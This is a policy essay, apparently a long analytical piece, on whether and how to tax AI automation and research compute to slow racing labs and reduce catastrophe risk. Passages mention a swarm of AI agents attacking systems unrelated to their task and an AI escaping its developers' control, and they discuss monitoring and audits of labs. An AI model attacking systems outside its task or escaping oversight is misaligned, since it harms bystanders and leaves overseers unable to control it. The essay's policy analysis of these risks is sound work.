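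Slowing adoption also means giving up some growth. The models in the table already include the output that firms lose by automating later, but Lehr and Restrepo leave out the possibility that firms learn by using a technology and that others benefit from what they learn. If that happens, adoption may be too slow even without a tax, and their tax should be subtracted from a subsidy that encourages adoption. For AI, that subsidy could easily be larger than a tax of 5% or 10%, in which case the right policy would be to reduce the subsidy temporarily rather than impose a tax.

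### AI and jobs so far

In 2025, the layoffs that technology companies blamed on AI made up roughly one in a thousand job departures in the United States. Falk and Tsoukalas report that more than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs that year, and that companies cited AI as a main reason in more than half of the cases. According to Bunn and Muresiano, Americans left or lost jobs about 63 million times in the same year, and employers made about as many hires.

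That count could be too high or too low. Bunn and Muresiano point out that many of the companies announcing such layoffs were in financial trouble or had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, so AI may be a convenient excuse. But the count covers only one industry, and firms can also replace people by not hiring, which a count of layoffs leaves out. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites early signs that AI is hurting entry-level workers most. AI also creates skilled jobs in expanding data centres and energy supply. Some of these pay more than the jobs AI replaces, though many may end when construction does.

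The effect is easier to see in single companies. Falk and Tsoukalas cite Salesforce, a business-software company that replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI. Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of them unnecessary. In earlier waves of displacement, people who lost their jobs suffered large and lasting falls in pay, and Falk and Tsoukalas see little evidence yet that AI will be different. The arguments for a temporary tax assume that workers earn less after they move to other work.

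So far, displacement looks too small to produce the spiral of lost customers that Falk and Tsoukalas describe. They say they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis under way. A sign of the spiral would be profits falling across an industry while its firms lay off large numbers of people, most likely in industries with many competing firms.

Because AI could either raise or lower wages, Choi and Connell propose that the government tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when they rise. Of the policies they compare, only this one improves welfare both when AI mostly replaces workers and when it mostly helps them. But real wages also fall when energy prices jump, so the government could end up taxing automation for a fall it didn't cause. And if average wages rose while bookkeepers' wages collapsed, the government would be subsidising the technology that caused the collapse.

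### Taxing the use of AI without slowing its improvement

In their study of routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo find that slowing adoption with a temporary tax on automation raises welfare, but that slower technological progress does not, even if the government has no such tax. Suppose AI can do a job for £12,000. A £1,000 tax raises the cost to firms to £13,000, and the treasury gets £1,000 for each job they still automate. If slower progress keeps the cost at £13,000, firms face the same price and workers get the same protection, but the £1,000 goes on extra chips and electricity. Costinot and Werning likewise conclude that technological progress is always welcome, even when governments have few ways to redistribute.

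Both results leave out catastrophes, so someone who thinks AI will never be dangerous can still want firms to replace workers more gradually. That person would tax the use of AI to do people's jobs, probably at no more than about 10%, and only until the affected workers have retrained or retired. The tax would not cover research compute. Someone who fears a catastrophe but not unemployment would tax research compute instead and let firms use existing systems as much as they like.

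## Would competing labs and countries go faster than is good for them all?

A catastrophe would ruin the lab that caused it, so labs have a selfish reason to be careful even without a tax. But a lab that slows down alone bears the whole burden and shares the benefit with its rivals. Countries face a similar problem, and they also worry that a rival might use the delay to take the lead.

### Paying for a benefit that others share

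Suppose each of three labs could slow down for a month. Slowing costs a lab £10 million in delayed sales, and each lab's slowdown reduces the risk of catastrophe by an amount worth £6 million to each of the three. A lab that slows alone loses £4 million overall, so it carries on, even though its slowdown would be worth £18 million to the three together. If all three slowed, each would be £8 million better off. But each would do better still, gaining £12 million, if it carried on while the other two slowed.

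A tax can fix this. A lab that carries on deprives the other two of £12 million. If the government charges it that amount, all three slow down, nobody pays the charge, and each lab ends up £8 million ahead.

Rivalry makes it harder to get labs to slow down. Suppose a lab that slows alone also loses £30 million of business to its competitors. Slowing alone now costs it £40 million, so a £12 million charge is too small to stop the labs from racing. Each lab would still gain £8 million if they all slowed, because none would lose customers to the others. The charge would have to be more than £34 million to get them to slow.

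So far the charge covers only the danger to other labs. If each lab's restraint were also worth £100 million to everyone else, a charge covering all the danger would be £112 million, which is easily enough.

### Three labs and one prize

Gan's paper on competition between labs uses the same hazard model and takeoff period as before, but with three labs. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on research and sticks to it. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business, and one also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as each business. A lab that arrives a year before both rivals wins leadership 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

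The table shows what the labs do under four arrangements. The 37-month figure comes from putting Gan's research share into the model's formula for arrival dates.

| Arrangement | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the harm that its own danger does to the three | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
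| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the share that is best for the three labs together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

At the racing speed, one more month of delay would cut the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. The labs as a group should be willing to delay for a much smaller reduction, because together they lose only a month's interest on future profits. A common rule would therefore keep slowing them until another month removed only 0.25 percentage points.

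A racing lab demands a larger reduction for two reasons. First, it counts only its own losses from a catastrophe, which are a third of the three labs' total, and this raises the reduction it demands from 0.25 points to 0.75. Second, the contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 points.

Gan gets that 7.5 by assuming that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then making the contest just strong enough for that to be their best choice. The model therefore shows that impatience and ignored danger can't explain such a fast race if the danger is 75%, but it doesn't measure how strong the rivalry between real labs is. Labs might also race because they think AI is fairly safe. If the danger at full speed were below about 12%, the labs in the model would go at least this fast without any contest. The median AI researcher in the surveys mentioned earlier puts the danger at 5% to 10%,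 so rivalry isn't needed to explain the speed of a lab whose managers agree.

The danger also rises with the number of labs. With two labs, the takeoff period lasts 28 months and the danger is 53%. With four or five, each lab spends everything on research except the 5% reserved for safety, and the danger reaches 81%.

### What would a tax on the danger leave?

Gan doesn't calculate a tax, but the second row of the table resembles the outcome of a tax that charges each lab for the danger it adds to the other two. What follows is an inference from those numbers.

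Such a tax would slow the race less than half as much as a common rule, adding 19 months to the takeoff period instead of 51. But it would remove most of the extra danger, because the first months of delay reduce the danger most. It would cut the probability of catastrophe by 42 percentage points out of a possible 69. If the probability at full speed were 25%, the tax would cut it to about 8%, compared with 4% under a common rule.

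To slow the labs all the way to the common rule's pace, the tax would also have to cancel what a lab gains by taking the prize from its rivals. At that pace, the tax for each month a lab saved would be about 2.7% of what the lab expects to be worth, and 2.5 of those percentage points would cancel the gain from taking the prize.

A government should hesitate before charging labs for the prize, though, because losing customers to a rival is a price effect, as it was for the old bakery. Gan's model leaves out customers, and if they benefit from getting a better AI system sooner, part of the winning lab's earnings reflects a real gain.

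The tax and the common rule in these calculations leave out people outside the labs, who have far more to lose. If each of the three labs were worth $2 trillion, they would have $6 trillion at stake in total. At the value of life that Jones uses, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, more than 500 times as much. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a tax based on the danger to the public would be far larger than one based on the danger to rival labs, and could easily exceed the prize. The government would still have to subtract from that tax the benefits to outsiders that labs ignore.

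Gan finds that labs would also slow to the pace set by the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead of the others. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they did publish.

### Could labs hold back by themselves?

In Gan's model, one lab achieves fairly little by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The danger falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one from binding all three labs. A joint pledge wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

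Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They study two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research raises a threshold at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the more advanced firm is above it. The firms can race or pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

In an example with invented numbers, racing makes a firm's profits grow at 40% a year, its rival's racing lowers that growth by 20 percentage points, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains half of the remaining 20%, or 10% a year. When the hazard above the threshold is less than 10% a year, racing is worth the risk to both firms and pacing can't last. A firm whose rival always races compares the hazard with half of its own 40%, or 20%. When the hazard is more than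 20% a year, even that firm does better to hold back for a while if it is ahead, so perpetual racing is no longer stable.

If the hazard is between 10% and 20%, the firms could end up either racing or pacing. Both would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

A fairly small tax might end the race in this middle range, although Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss taxes. Suppose the hazard is 18% a year, and a tax reduces the profit growth due to a firm's own progress from 40% to 35%. Racing is then stable only if the hazard is below 17.5%, so the race ends. The firms could keep pacing after the government removed the tax, because pacing was already stable without it.

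Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. In the example, a firm that raced in secret for a year would be six months ahead before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think firms can benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

The two models give different results on voluntary restraint mainly because Gan's labs choose a speed once and can't respond when a rival breaks a promise, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can threaten to race. Those firms can also choose a completely safe pace, which Gan's labs can't. Real labs can respond to one another, but nobody knows whether a safe pace exists or how fast it would be.

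In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Staying out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by its rivals, so it may as well compete for the prize.

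In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the money on safety. A tax that cut those firms' budgets could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". Exempting safety research from the tax would reduce this problem if the government could tell it apart from other research.

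### Amodei's proposal and the White House Accord

The best-known call for joint restraint comes from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

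He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

Amodei's plan has three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
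- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. This fits the free-rider problem well, because admitting evaluators hurts a lab much less than falling behind would, and it makes a later agreement on speed easier to check.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A leader may well like a rule that keeps every firm in its current position. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, though, firms can want common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to cut corners, whoever is ahead. Amodei's support is therefore weak evidence about whether slowing would benefit the public, and the case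 for slowing has to rest on the arguments about danger and delay.

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after Karpf's article, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not address the speed of AI development. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

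Gan applies the racing model to the accord and concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% of compute to 25%, the danger would fall from 75% to only 54%, because the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. If a common rule also limited research, the danger would fall to 4%.

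The audits may indirectly help slow development, because a later agreement or tax is easier to enforce if outsiders can see what a lab is doing. But the accord doesn't require labs to publish the results, so rivals may learn little from them.

### What if the research moves abroad?

A national tax could in principle substitute for the rule the labs lack, but it wouldn't bind labs in other countries. ITIF argues that an American compute tax would drive investment away while doing little to slow AI worldwide. It names Brazil and Mexico as new hotspots for data centres, along with the United Arab Emirates, which has wanted to be a hub for years.

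The earlier example of a £20 tax shows how much this matters. Labs gave up 20 units of research compute, which spared outsiders £400 of harm and cost the labs £200. Suppose a fraction *ℓ* of those units reappears in foreign labs and does just as much harm to the country with the tax. Its gain is then

£400 × (1 − *ℓ*) − £200,

which is zero if half of the research reappears abroad. Economists call this movement leakage. It also lowers the best tax from *e* to *e*(1 − *ℓ*), so with a harm of £20 a unit and leakage of a quarter, the best tax is £15. If foreign labs were twice as dangerous, leakage of only a quarter would wipe out the gain from the £20 tax.

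If all the research that a tax prevents at home is done abroad instead, the tax doesn't slow AI development. A slower worldwide pace would still be a public good, but the country would have given up research without providing that good.

ITIF gives no estimate of *ℓ*. Its examples show that companies can build data centres elsewhere, which is a serious problem for a tax on data centres. But a government could instead tax an American lab on all its research compute, including what it uses in Brazil, though the lab might then try to move its headquarters too. It could also collect the tax from the chipmaker, so that the tax covered chips used abroad.

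Chip supply is concentrated enough to make this plausible. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that China is "several years behind" America in producing frontier chips in quantity. America has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, and in January 2025 it tried to cap exports to most countries. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, sees that attempt as proof that America is willing and able to control access. However, smugglers have still got advanced chips into China.

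The United States already has something like a tax on foreign compute. Babic and Wong (2026) report that in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, with a 25% fee on all sales. A fee makes those chips more expensive than they would be under free trade, but it gives Chinese labs more compute than a ban would. The effect on leakage therefore depends on what policy the fee replaces as well as on its rate.

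### Handing the lead to China

Leakage only cancels the benefit of slowing. A stronger objection is that slowing could let China take the lead, which would leave America worse off than if it had not slowed. Amodei wants coordinated pacing partly because it would preserve America's lead, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

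In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls the democracies' lead in compute substantial but contrasts it with their position in model intelligence. In the favourable scenario, America closes the loopholes in its export controls, stops rivals copying its models, and ends up 12 to 24 months ahead, which suggests that the present lead in models is shorter. These estimates come from an interested party, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and benefits from the controls it recommends.

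A country with a lead can use some of it for safety. If America is a year ahead and slows by six months, it is still six months ahead. The lead may shrink by less than that, because followers learn from the leader. Suppose half of Chinese progress comes from copying American models. If American labs work at half speed for a year, they make six months' progress and Chinese labs make nine. The gap shrinks from twelve months to nine. If Chinese progress didn't depend on copying, it would shrink to six. Copying does seem to matter. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to learn from its Claude models.

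A lab or country with a lead of only a few months can slow down much less before its rivals catch up. It also has to keep that lead until the most dangerous stage, when extra time may be most useful.

Countries have more reason than labs to slow down, because America's government is responsible for 340 million people, while a lab answers mostly to its shareholders. A slowdown that lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, so America might find it worthwhile even if no other country slowed down. Voters might support it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes the argument that "they" will build AI if "we" don't, reports a 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

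In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. That may be false for AI if two countries racing are much more dangerous than one. Slowing at home is worthwhile, leaving aside its other costs, when

*D* − *F* > *Q* × *L*,

where *D* is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe from slowing at home, *F* is the danger that foreign labs add in response, *Q* is the increase in the chance that a rival gains a lasting lead, and *L* is how bad that would be compared with a catastrophe. Suppose an American slowdown removes 5 percentage points of danger, foreign labs add back 2, and the chance of a lasting Chinese lead rises by 10 points. The slowdown is then worthwhile if such a lead would be less than 30% as bad as a catastrophe.

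People who disagree about China are often arguing about different terms in this inequality. ITIF's argument is mostly about *F*. It is strong if foreign labs have the chips and engineers to take over whatever work American labs give up, and weak if they are already using all the chips they can get. Settling this would require measuring how much foreign research expands when American research slows.

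*Q* depends on whether leads last. A RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that grows because a country earns money from its better AI and reinvests it in still better AI, until rivals can't catch up. If AI works like that, a country that falls a few months behind at the wrong time could stay behind permanently. But losing a lead may do little harm if followers can copy the leader and catch up.

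The value of *L* is the most disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model doesn't automatically produce military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why America should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make these factors irrelevant. If it couldn't, winning the race would bring the same catastrophe as losing it, and *L* would matter little.

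### Taxing together

If countries adopted the same tax at the same time, much of the research could not avoid it by moving abroad. In the example with leakage of a quarter, a country acting alone should charge £15 a unit, but countries that together covered all the leading labs could charge the full £20. Each could keep its own revenue, so they would only have to agree on the rate. A country could also promise to start its tax when its rivals started theirs, which would limit the risk of committing first.

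Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between America and China. If so, the two countries could slow down together without much trust, as long as both thought the danger was high and could quickly see if the other cheated. But the two countries may not agree about the danger, and states are good at hiding military research. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the usual theory of investment predicts that countries would wait when so much is uncertain, yet both are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe.

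*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race (2026)* proposes rewarding labs for cooperating as well as charging them. An intermediary arranges for labs to share compute and data, and collects a fee that covers the extra danger from the faster progress that sharing allows. A lab that bypasses the intermediary loses access to future deals. The scheme works only if sharing is worth much more to labs than the fee, and if they would find it expensive to make deals directly. Rival governments may be reluctant to let their labs share anything so valuable.

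A coalition of democracies would be easier to assemble and could cover most of the leading labs. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that such a coalition is inadequate for dangers that cross borders, and proposes a United Nations process for verifying what the most advanced systems can do. The politics are difficult at present. In October 2026, The Star reported that Trump had refused to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents.

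A signed agreement to tax AI research might not slow it down. A government could charge its labs £20 for each unit of research compute and quietly give them £20 a unit in research grants, so the labs would use as much compute as before. The agreement would therefore have to cover subsidies too, and inspectors would need to check the labs' compute use as well as their tax payments.

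## How high would the tax have to be?

A corrective tax has to match the harm it corrects. If that harm is a risk of catastrophe, its size is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the value of what would be destroyed. Nobody has measured the probability, but economists have long put prices on small risks of death.

### What is a lower risk worth?

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so economists say these people value a life at $10 million. American government agencies use similar figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

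Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

In the model, people spend part of their income on reducing the danger for ten years and consume the rest. At the end of the ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. People should keep adding to the spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. In the basic case, the risk is 1% without any spending, money can remove half of it, and a year's GDP removes half of that half. So

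risk = 1% × [½ + ½ × (½)ᴳ],

where *G* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

Jones finds that the best spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. That share falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then runs 10 million simulations that draw the uncertain numbers from ranges, such as 0 to 2% for the initial risk. The best spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It is zero in a third of them, because the risk is so small or so hard to reduce that even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

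These percentages are too high for the risks that Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, while cutting a 1% risk to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper measures spending in ten-year units and the value of life in one-year units. With both in the same units, the best spending is zero until the risk reaches about 2.4%, then rises to 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at 10%. Jones's large numbers therefore make sense if the risk is 5% to 10%, as the median answers of surveyed AI researchers suggest, but not if it is 1%.

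In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100 billion a year on AI safety is easy to justify. If each life is valued at $10 million, ten years of that spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that all Americans die by about 0.03 percentage points. In a *Discussion* of Jones's paper, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions how anyone would know whether it did, since the costs of fighting Covid were well defined but it is less clear what money spent on AI safety would buy. Many of the measures that experts propose would also slow AI development, so spending on safety is hard to separate from slowing down. Human extinction may also be worse than the deaths of everyone alive, in which case $10 million a person is too little.

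Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, to pay for safety research, but doesn't calculate a rate.

### From a percentage point of compute to a price

Gan's scenario with three racing labs provides the missing probability. Suppose all three labs raise the share of compute they use for research from 50% to 51% and keep it there throughout the takeoff.

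1. The takeoff period ends 0.11 months sooner.
2. At this speed each month saved adds 0.083 to the total hazard, so saving 0.11 months adds about 0.009.
3. In this scenario humanity has only a 25% chance of avoiding a catastrophe anyway, so the extra hazard raises the probability of catastrophe by a quarter of 0.009, or about 0.23 percentage points.
4. At Jones's value, all American lives together are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a 0.23-point risk to them costs about $7.9 trillion.

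That is about $23,000 for each American. The tax rate also depends on what the compute costs. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. If all three labs started at that level and doubled their compute every six months at constant prices, 1% of their compute over 18 months would cost $6 billion. The harm is about 1,300 times as large, so the tax would be $1,300 on each dollar of research compute.

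The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs. In the first four rows, safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. In the last, it achieves nothing, so the value of a month is negative.

| Danger at full speed | Change in probability of catastrophe | Harm from one more point of compute | Tax per dollar of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | +0.23 points | $7.9 trillion | $1,300 |
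| 25% | +0.14 points | $4.9 trillion | $820 |
| 5% | +0.03 points | $1.1 trillion | $185 |
| 0.14% (a thousandth of the first row's hazard) | +0.0009 points | $31 billion | $5 |
| 75%, and safety research achieves nothing | −0.07 points | −$2.4 trillion | −$410 (a subsidy) |

The thousandfold smaller danger still gives a tax of 500%, because $3.4 quadrillion is so large. But the table leaves out everything that outsiders gain from faster development. If the most capable AI would prevent almost all deaths, as Bostrom hopes, and labs ignore the lives they save, then finishing 0.11 months sooner would save about 24,000 American lives, worth $240 billion, provided no catastrophe happened. Including this benefit hardly changes the first two rows, but it turns the $5 tax into a subsidy of about $35. The medical benefit offsets the expected harm when the danger is about 1%.

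The other numbers matter less. Jones's simulations use values of life from $5 million to $15 million, which would change the tax by a factor of three. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that a percentage point of research saves 0.07 months if the takeoff period lasts 9 months and 0.15 if it lasts 36. Labs may also do more research than the scenario assumes. Anthropic's stock-market filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes free users and some safety work. With a research share of 65%, a percentage point saves 0.09 months. Counting everyone on Earth at the American value would multiply the harm by 24, but it would also multiply the subsidy in the last row by 24. Whether to tax at all, and whether the rate is $5 or $1,300, depends almost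 entirely on what one believes about the danger and about safety research.

### How much delay would a tax buy?

Even a large cut in research compute delays AI only modestly. In Gan's model, halving the research share of compute from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 22.1, for two reasons. Labs drop their least useful experiments first, so halving research compute reduces the pace by just 29%. A lab that falls behind also reaches each later stage with more chips, because its total compute keeps growing.

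The table gives the effect of larger and smaller cuts in the 75% scenario. The figures for shares of 45% and 25% come from applying Gan's formulas.

| Research share | Cut in research compute | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 18 months | 75% |
| 45% | 10% | 18.6 months | 74% |
| 25% | 50% | 22.1 months | 66% |
| 7.7% | 85% | 30 months | 47% |
| 3.1% | 94% | 37 months | 33% |

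A small cut achieves little, and each further percentage point achieves more than the last. Cutting research compute from 7.7% to 3.1% lowers the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points for each point cut, 13 times the effect of the first point below 50%. A corrective tax should equal the harm at the level of research the labs end up doing, so the rates in the earlier table, which start from 50%, are too low for a deep cut.

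How large a tax would produce these cuts depends on how strongly labs respond to the price of compute, but the published estimates are for customers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, find that a 10% price rise reduces purchases of AI output by roughly 10% in the short run (an elasticity just above one). They call the estimates preliminary. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) doesn't establish whether a higher price makes developers use more or fewer tokens for a given amount of output. As AI became cheaper for its quality, the average coding agent request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, but requests may also have grown because models had become able to do longer tasks.

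Suppose labs' demand for research compute has an elasticity of exactly one, so doubling the price halves the quantity they use. A 10% tax would then delay the end of the takeoff period by about half a month, and a 100% tax would delay it by four months. A 500% tax would cut research compute to a sixth and delay the end by about 11 months. A 130,000% tax would cut the research share to 0.04%, below the share the three labs would choose together under a common rule, so it would come close to a ban. If the elasticity were only a half, halving research compute would take a 300% tax.

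The labs' recent spending suggests that they may not be very sensitive to price. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025. Sacra reports that the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 was more than four times the figure a year earlier, and that some of it went on expensive short-term capacity. At that rate of growth, halving a lab's compute would set it back by about six months. However, a lab that spends more because its revenue is growing might still cut back sharply if chips cost twice as much.

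The blogger thezvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, objects to small taxes on AI use for a similar reason. The price of computing falls so quickly that a tax causes only a short delay unless it makes up most of the cost of using a model. If the price fell by 30% a year, a 10% tax would leave buyers paying what they would have paid about three months earlier without it.

Labs could also try to replace compute with researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily they can do this and gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, compute and research labour are strong substitutes, so labs could make up for some of the lost chips by hiring people. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most capable systems, labs need both in nearly fixed proportions, so a tax on compute would slow research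 much more.

The tax needed also depends on how dangerous labs believe their models are. Gan cites a result by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A lab certain its models are safe ignores even the danger to itself, so a tax high enough for a worried lab may be too low for a confident one.

### Can expensive compute make labs less careful?

Gan assumes that labs always spend 5% of their compute on safety, but real labs could respond to a tax by cutting their safety work as well as their research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), using a model in which competing labs buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The lab with the better system is more likely to win a prize, and a disaster hurts all the labs.

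A lab's odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

(safety compute)^*α* ÷ (performance)^*θ*,

and its performance is proportional to (performance compute)^*β*. Here *α* and *β* measure how much extra compute helps with safety and with performance, and *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. When the labs are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if

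*θ* > *α*/*β*.

To see why, suppose that *α* and *β* are both ½, and that a tax makes a lab halve its compute for both purposes. Its safety work becomes less effective, but its system is also less capable and so easier to make safe. If *θ* is 2, the second effect is stronger. A lab with odds of 3 to 1 of avoiding a disaster, or 75%, now has an 81% chance. If *θ* is ½, the loss of safety work matters more, and the chance falls to 72%. (In the full model labs also change how they divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues checked their result by solving many numerical cases, and did not prove it.)

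Someone who thinks much more capable systems will be much harder to control should expect *θ* to be high and a tax to help. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study that might point the other way, because helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as language models grew. But the models in that study were far weaker than today's, and making a chatbot polite is a different task from keeping control of an AI that does its own research.

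The model doesn't include calendar time, so it leaves out the safety knowledge that accumulates during a delay. A tax that caused a long enough delay could therefore reduce the total danger even if it made each system less safe for its level of capability.

Taxing some labs more than others can also backfire. In the model, making compute almost free for one lab brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can't keep up and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. But a modest discount may raise that chance, even if it goes to the more careful lab, because the rivals spend less on safety to stay in the race. A government that exempted a trusted lab from a compute tax would run the same risk.

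Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests attaching conditions to the price, such as a discount for labs that pass a safety audit. A lab would then lose money by cutting the safety work the audit checks.

### Should the first lab pay more?

A single tax rate suits carbon dioxide because a tonne does about the same damage whoever emits it. The harm from AI research may vary much more from lab to lab. The first lab to train a system at a new level of capability exposes everyone to dangers nobody has dealt with before. A lab that reaches the same level six months later may add little danger, and a university that trains a small model adds almost none. If so, a flat tax would charge the leading lab too little and everyone else too much.

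In Gan's scenario, half of the hazard comes from making advances and half from running dangerous systems. If only the leader's advances are dangerous, but all three labs' systems are equally dangerous to run, the leader causes two thirds of the total hazard and each of the other labs causes a sixth.

A government could allow for this by charging a higher rate at the frontier. thezvi proposes a tax on training runs that rises more than proportionally with a model's size, compute and data. The government could also exempt models well below the current frontier, and move the threshold up as the best models improve. Either rule would spare most universities and small companies. But a lab's experiments are not each tied to one model, so a tax on training runs would miss much of the research that makes the next model possible.

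Followers' research also makes the leader's more dangerous, because the leader hurries partly to stay ahead of them. If followers paid nothing while the leader paid a high rate, they would catch up, and the leader would have less time to work on safety before losing its lead. Every lab would also have a reason to let another go first. That would slow frontier development, as supporters of the tax want, but it would leave several labs at nearly the same level, each waiting for the others to move.

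### Who collects after a catastrophe?

thezvi asks of a tax on AI use, "when do you pay your taxes? Who is making you?" A tax authority takes months or years to pursue an unpaid bill, while a dangerous AI system might spread in days. If the system had escaped its developers' control, nobody would be paying for its computing at all.

That objection defeats any charge that comes due after the harm. It also applies to lawsuits, although a reader of the same post prefers liability law. No court can award damages after human extinction, and even in a smaller disaster, a lab worth $2 trillion could pay for only 200,000 deaths at $10 million each. A tax on research compute avoids the problem because the lab pays during the research, whether or not anything goes wrong. The tax only has to slow labs' progress before an AI escapes, not stop one afterward. thezvi also thinks a tax on training runs would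 be far easier to enforce than one on use, since officials would have fewer places to watch and could check whether the developer of any model in use had paid.

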